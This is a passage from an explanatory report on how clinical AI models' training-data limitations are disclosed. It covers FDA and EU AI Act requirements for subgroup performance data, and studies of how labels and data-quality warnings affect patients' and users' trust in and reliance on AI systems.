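The same paper shows how a plausible cause can become an accepted one. Alderman and colleagues mention a kidney-injury model that did worse for women "because of sex imbalance in its training data", but Cao's team doubted that the imbalance explained the whole gap. A hospital that accepts the simpler explanation might assume that adding women to the training set has solved the problem, and so might not ask for a new test.

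### What regulators require

These standards are voluntary unless a journal, funder or regulator adopts them. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. It recommended that companies describe the people in their training and test data and analyse performance separately by traits such as sex, age and ethnicity. Even final FDA guidance is not legally binding on companies.

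Companies have so far disclosed much less than this. In 2025, Windecker and colleagues reviewed the public summaries of 903 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised. Of these summaries, 505 reported a clinical performance study. Among those 505, 29% gave sex-specific data and 23% addressed age groups, which is 16% and 13% of all 903 devices. An earlier review of 692 devices by Muralidharan and colleagues found that 3.6% of the summaries reported the race or ethnicity of study participants.

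These figures describe what the public can see, and FDA reviewers may have received more information. They also don't show that the devices work badly for anyone. But a hospital often can't learn from the summary whether a device works as well for women as for men, and would have to ask the manufacturer.

The European Union has gone further by making representative data a legal requirement, but the rules do not yet apply to medical devices. Article 10 of the AI Act requires that the training, validation and test data for systems the law classes as high-risk be relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, taking into account the people on whom the system will be used. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe, where appropriate, performance for specific groups. Article 13 may be more useful to a hospital because it concerns how the system performs.

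Companies now have longer to prepare. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, and according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it entered into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for the high-risk requirements, which include Article 10:

| Type of high-risk AI | Requirements apply from |
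|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Most clinical prediction models that count as high-risk will fall under the later date because they are medical devices, but Article 10 may not apply to them even then. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed revising the medical-device laws so that AI medical devices would remain within the scope of the AI Act but no longer have to meet its high-risk requirements, as the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) explains. The Commission could still add specific rules later.

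The July amendments did not make that change. Team-NB, an association of the bodies that certify medical devices in Europe, stresses in *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that the AI Act's requirements still apply directly to these devices. But in *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), Taylor Wessing expects the EU to settle how the two sets of rules fit together when it revises the device laws. If the Commission's proposal became law before August 2028, Article 10 might never apply directly to a model like the one the hospital is considering.

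Another amendment could make subgroup testing easier. To compare results by ethnicity, a company needs data on patients' ethnicity, which EU privacy law treats as especially sensitive. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* reports that companies may now process such data to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and they meet certain safeguards. Sex and age are not in that protected category, so privacy law gave companies little reason to leave out results for women even before the amendment.

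### Do labels change what patients think?

The experiments on disclosure have variously measured whether people say a label is clear, understand it correctly, trust the model more or less because of it, and follow the model in the right cases. Success on one of these measures doesn't guarantee success on the next.

*Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* tested labels on 340 US patients, who imagined their doctor had recommended a smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. In the first experiment, each person compared 16 pairs of labels and chose which device they would trust more and which they would be more likely to use. The table shows how each piece of information changed the probability of choosing a device, in percentage points.

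| Information on the label | Trust | Willingness to use |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory approval | 19.3 | 13.3 |
| High rather than low performance | 16.6 | 14.9 |
| Checks by a health professional | 15.5 | 17.9 |
| Benefit compared with usual care | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| Data sharing only with the patient's consent | 9.0 | 10.9 |
| Endorsement by experts | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| External rather than internal validation | 2.8 | 3.6 |
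| Proactive rather than reactive safety checks | 0.1 (not significant) | 0.7 (not significant) |

High performance had about six times as much effect on trust as external validation. If patients assumed that internal and external tests were equally good evidence, they gave validation too little weight, because a model's performance often drops when researchers test it elsewhere. But the label did not describe the people in either test, and patients who could not tell whether an external test included people like them had little reason to give it more weight.

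In the second experiment, patients rated one label at a time, as they would in a clinic, and external validation had no detectable effect on their trust, doubts, or intention to use the device. Hsee's work on evaluability would predict this result for a fact that is hard to judge without a comparison. The researchers suggest that phrases such as "tested and evaluated" may have convinced patients that the basic checks had been done, whichever kind of validation the label described.

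Regulatory approval, by contrast, made patients less likely to say they would seek a second opinion. They may assume approval means that someone has checked the device on people like them, but the public summaries of authorised devices often contain no evidence of such a check.

In about 84% of responses, patients agreed that the label was easy to understand. The study did not test whether they could explain the difference between internal and external validation, so the label may have seemed clearer than it was. High rather than low performance raised trust by 22 points among patients who were better at reading health information and by 11 points among the others. A label may therefore be less useful to patients who find health information harder to read.

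### Understanding a limitation without acting on it

In a 2021 study, Anik and Bunt explained training data more directly, by giving people descriptions of the data behind several imaginary AI systems. The descriptions affected how trustworthy participants thought a system was and helped them assess its fairness. This is good evidence that ordinary users can understand such information, but the researchers studied opinions about systems and did not test whether participants became better at deciding when to follow one.

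In a 2026 skin-lesion experiment by Ventura and colleagues, some participants were warned that rotating or blurring a photograph could change the model's result. They averaged 4.0 out of 5 on a check of whether they understood this, compared with 3.4 for everyone else. But the warning did not reliably change their overall trust in the system.

The warning's apparent effect on ratings of individual predictions is hard to interpret because the example predictions shown with it may have contributed. The warned group saw two examples, and it differed most clearly from a group that saw neither the examples nor the warning. A third group saw the same kind of examples without the warning, and its trust did not differ significantly from the warned group's.

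All participants also saw a score from 0 to 100 for how closely each image resembled the model's training data. In one case, the model rated the risk of melanoma at 98, but the resemblance score was only 11. A user could use such a score to identify which predictions an unrepresentative training set affects. Because everyone received it, the experiment can't show whether it helped. Ventura and colleagues recorded only ratings, so the experiment also can't show whether participants would have acted differently on a prediction with a low resemblance score.

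In 2022, Chiang and Yin measured how short lessons on machine learning affected people's reliance on a model. Participants took a lesson and then did a task with the model's help, including on cases unlike its training data. Those who were good at the task relied less on the model where they could do better themselves, but only if the lesson was interactive and covered the particular model they were using. The lessons made no difference to how much weaker participants relied on the model. That is understandable, because knowing that a model may be wrong is of limited use to someone with no better answer. A doctor who learns that a model is unreliable for women needs another way to reach a diagnosis, such as a further test.

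### A label for data quality

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a warning about data stops people from relying on a model that has performed well. Its 330 participants faced 30 decisions about skin cancer, loan applications and fake hotel reviews, and could answer each one themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. A third of the bad systems had a high accuracy score from testing, but had poor data and would not work on the cases at hand.

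Some participants saw no information about the systems, and others saw each system's accuracy score. A third group, of 30 people, saw both the accuracy score and a label for the quality of each system's data. Participants earned money for each correct answer and learned after each decision whether the answer was right.

The accuracy score did not change how often people used the AI systems, but it helped them choose better ones. When three of the ten systems were bad, people who saw the scores got about 1.2 more answers right in every ten than people who saw nothing. When six were bad, the gain was about 0.8, and when nine were bad, there was no clear gain. In that last case, four systems had high scores but only one of them was good, so a participant who picked a high-scoring system at random would be right about a third of the time. The best strategy was to ignore the systems, but many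 people kept using them.

Adding the data-quality label made a large difference. When there were nine bad systems, people who saw both labels got about three more answers right in every ten than people who saw no labels, and they almost never chose a bad system. They evidently did not let a high accuracy score outweigh a warning about the data. This contrasts with the experiments in which people looked at training images and saw no problem.

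However, the label made the task much easier than the one hospital staff face, because it described the data as poor and a tutorial had explained what that meant. Staff who read that 94% of the training patients were men have to work out for themselves whether this makes the data poor for their patient. The bad systems in the experiment were also wrong far more often than a real medical model would be, so participants could quickly see from feedback that the warning was right.

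The labels almost eliminated reliance on bad systems, but people still relied too little on good ones. Even with full information, they handed over only 58% of their decisions, although they could identify a system that was right 90% of the time. Erlei and colleagues calculate that this cost people about a fifth of what they could have earned, and suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons.

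A hospital could borrow the idea by putting a plain judgement beside each prediction, such as "too few women in the test to know how well this works for her", so that staff don't have to interpret the figures during a busy shift. But someone would have to decide how many women are enough, and a short label can't convey whether the model has failed on women or nobody has properly tested it on them. The hospital would need different wording for the two cases, because the first is a reason to stop using the model for women and the second is a reason to test it.
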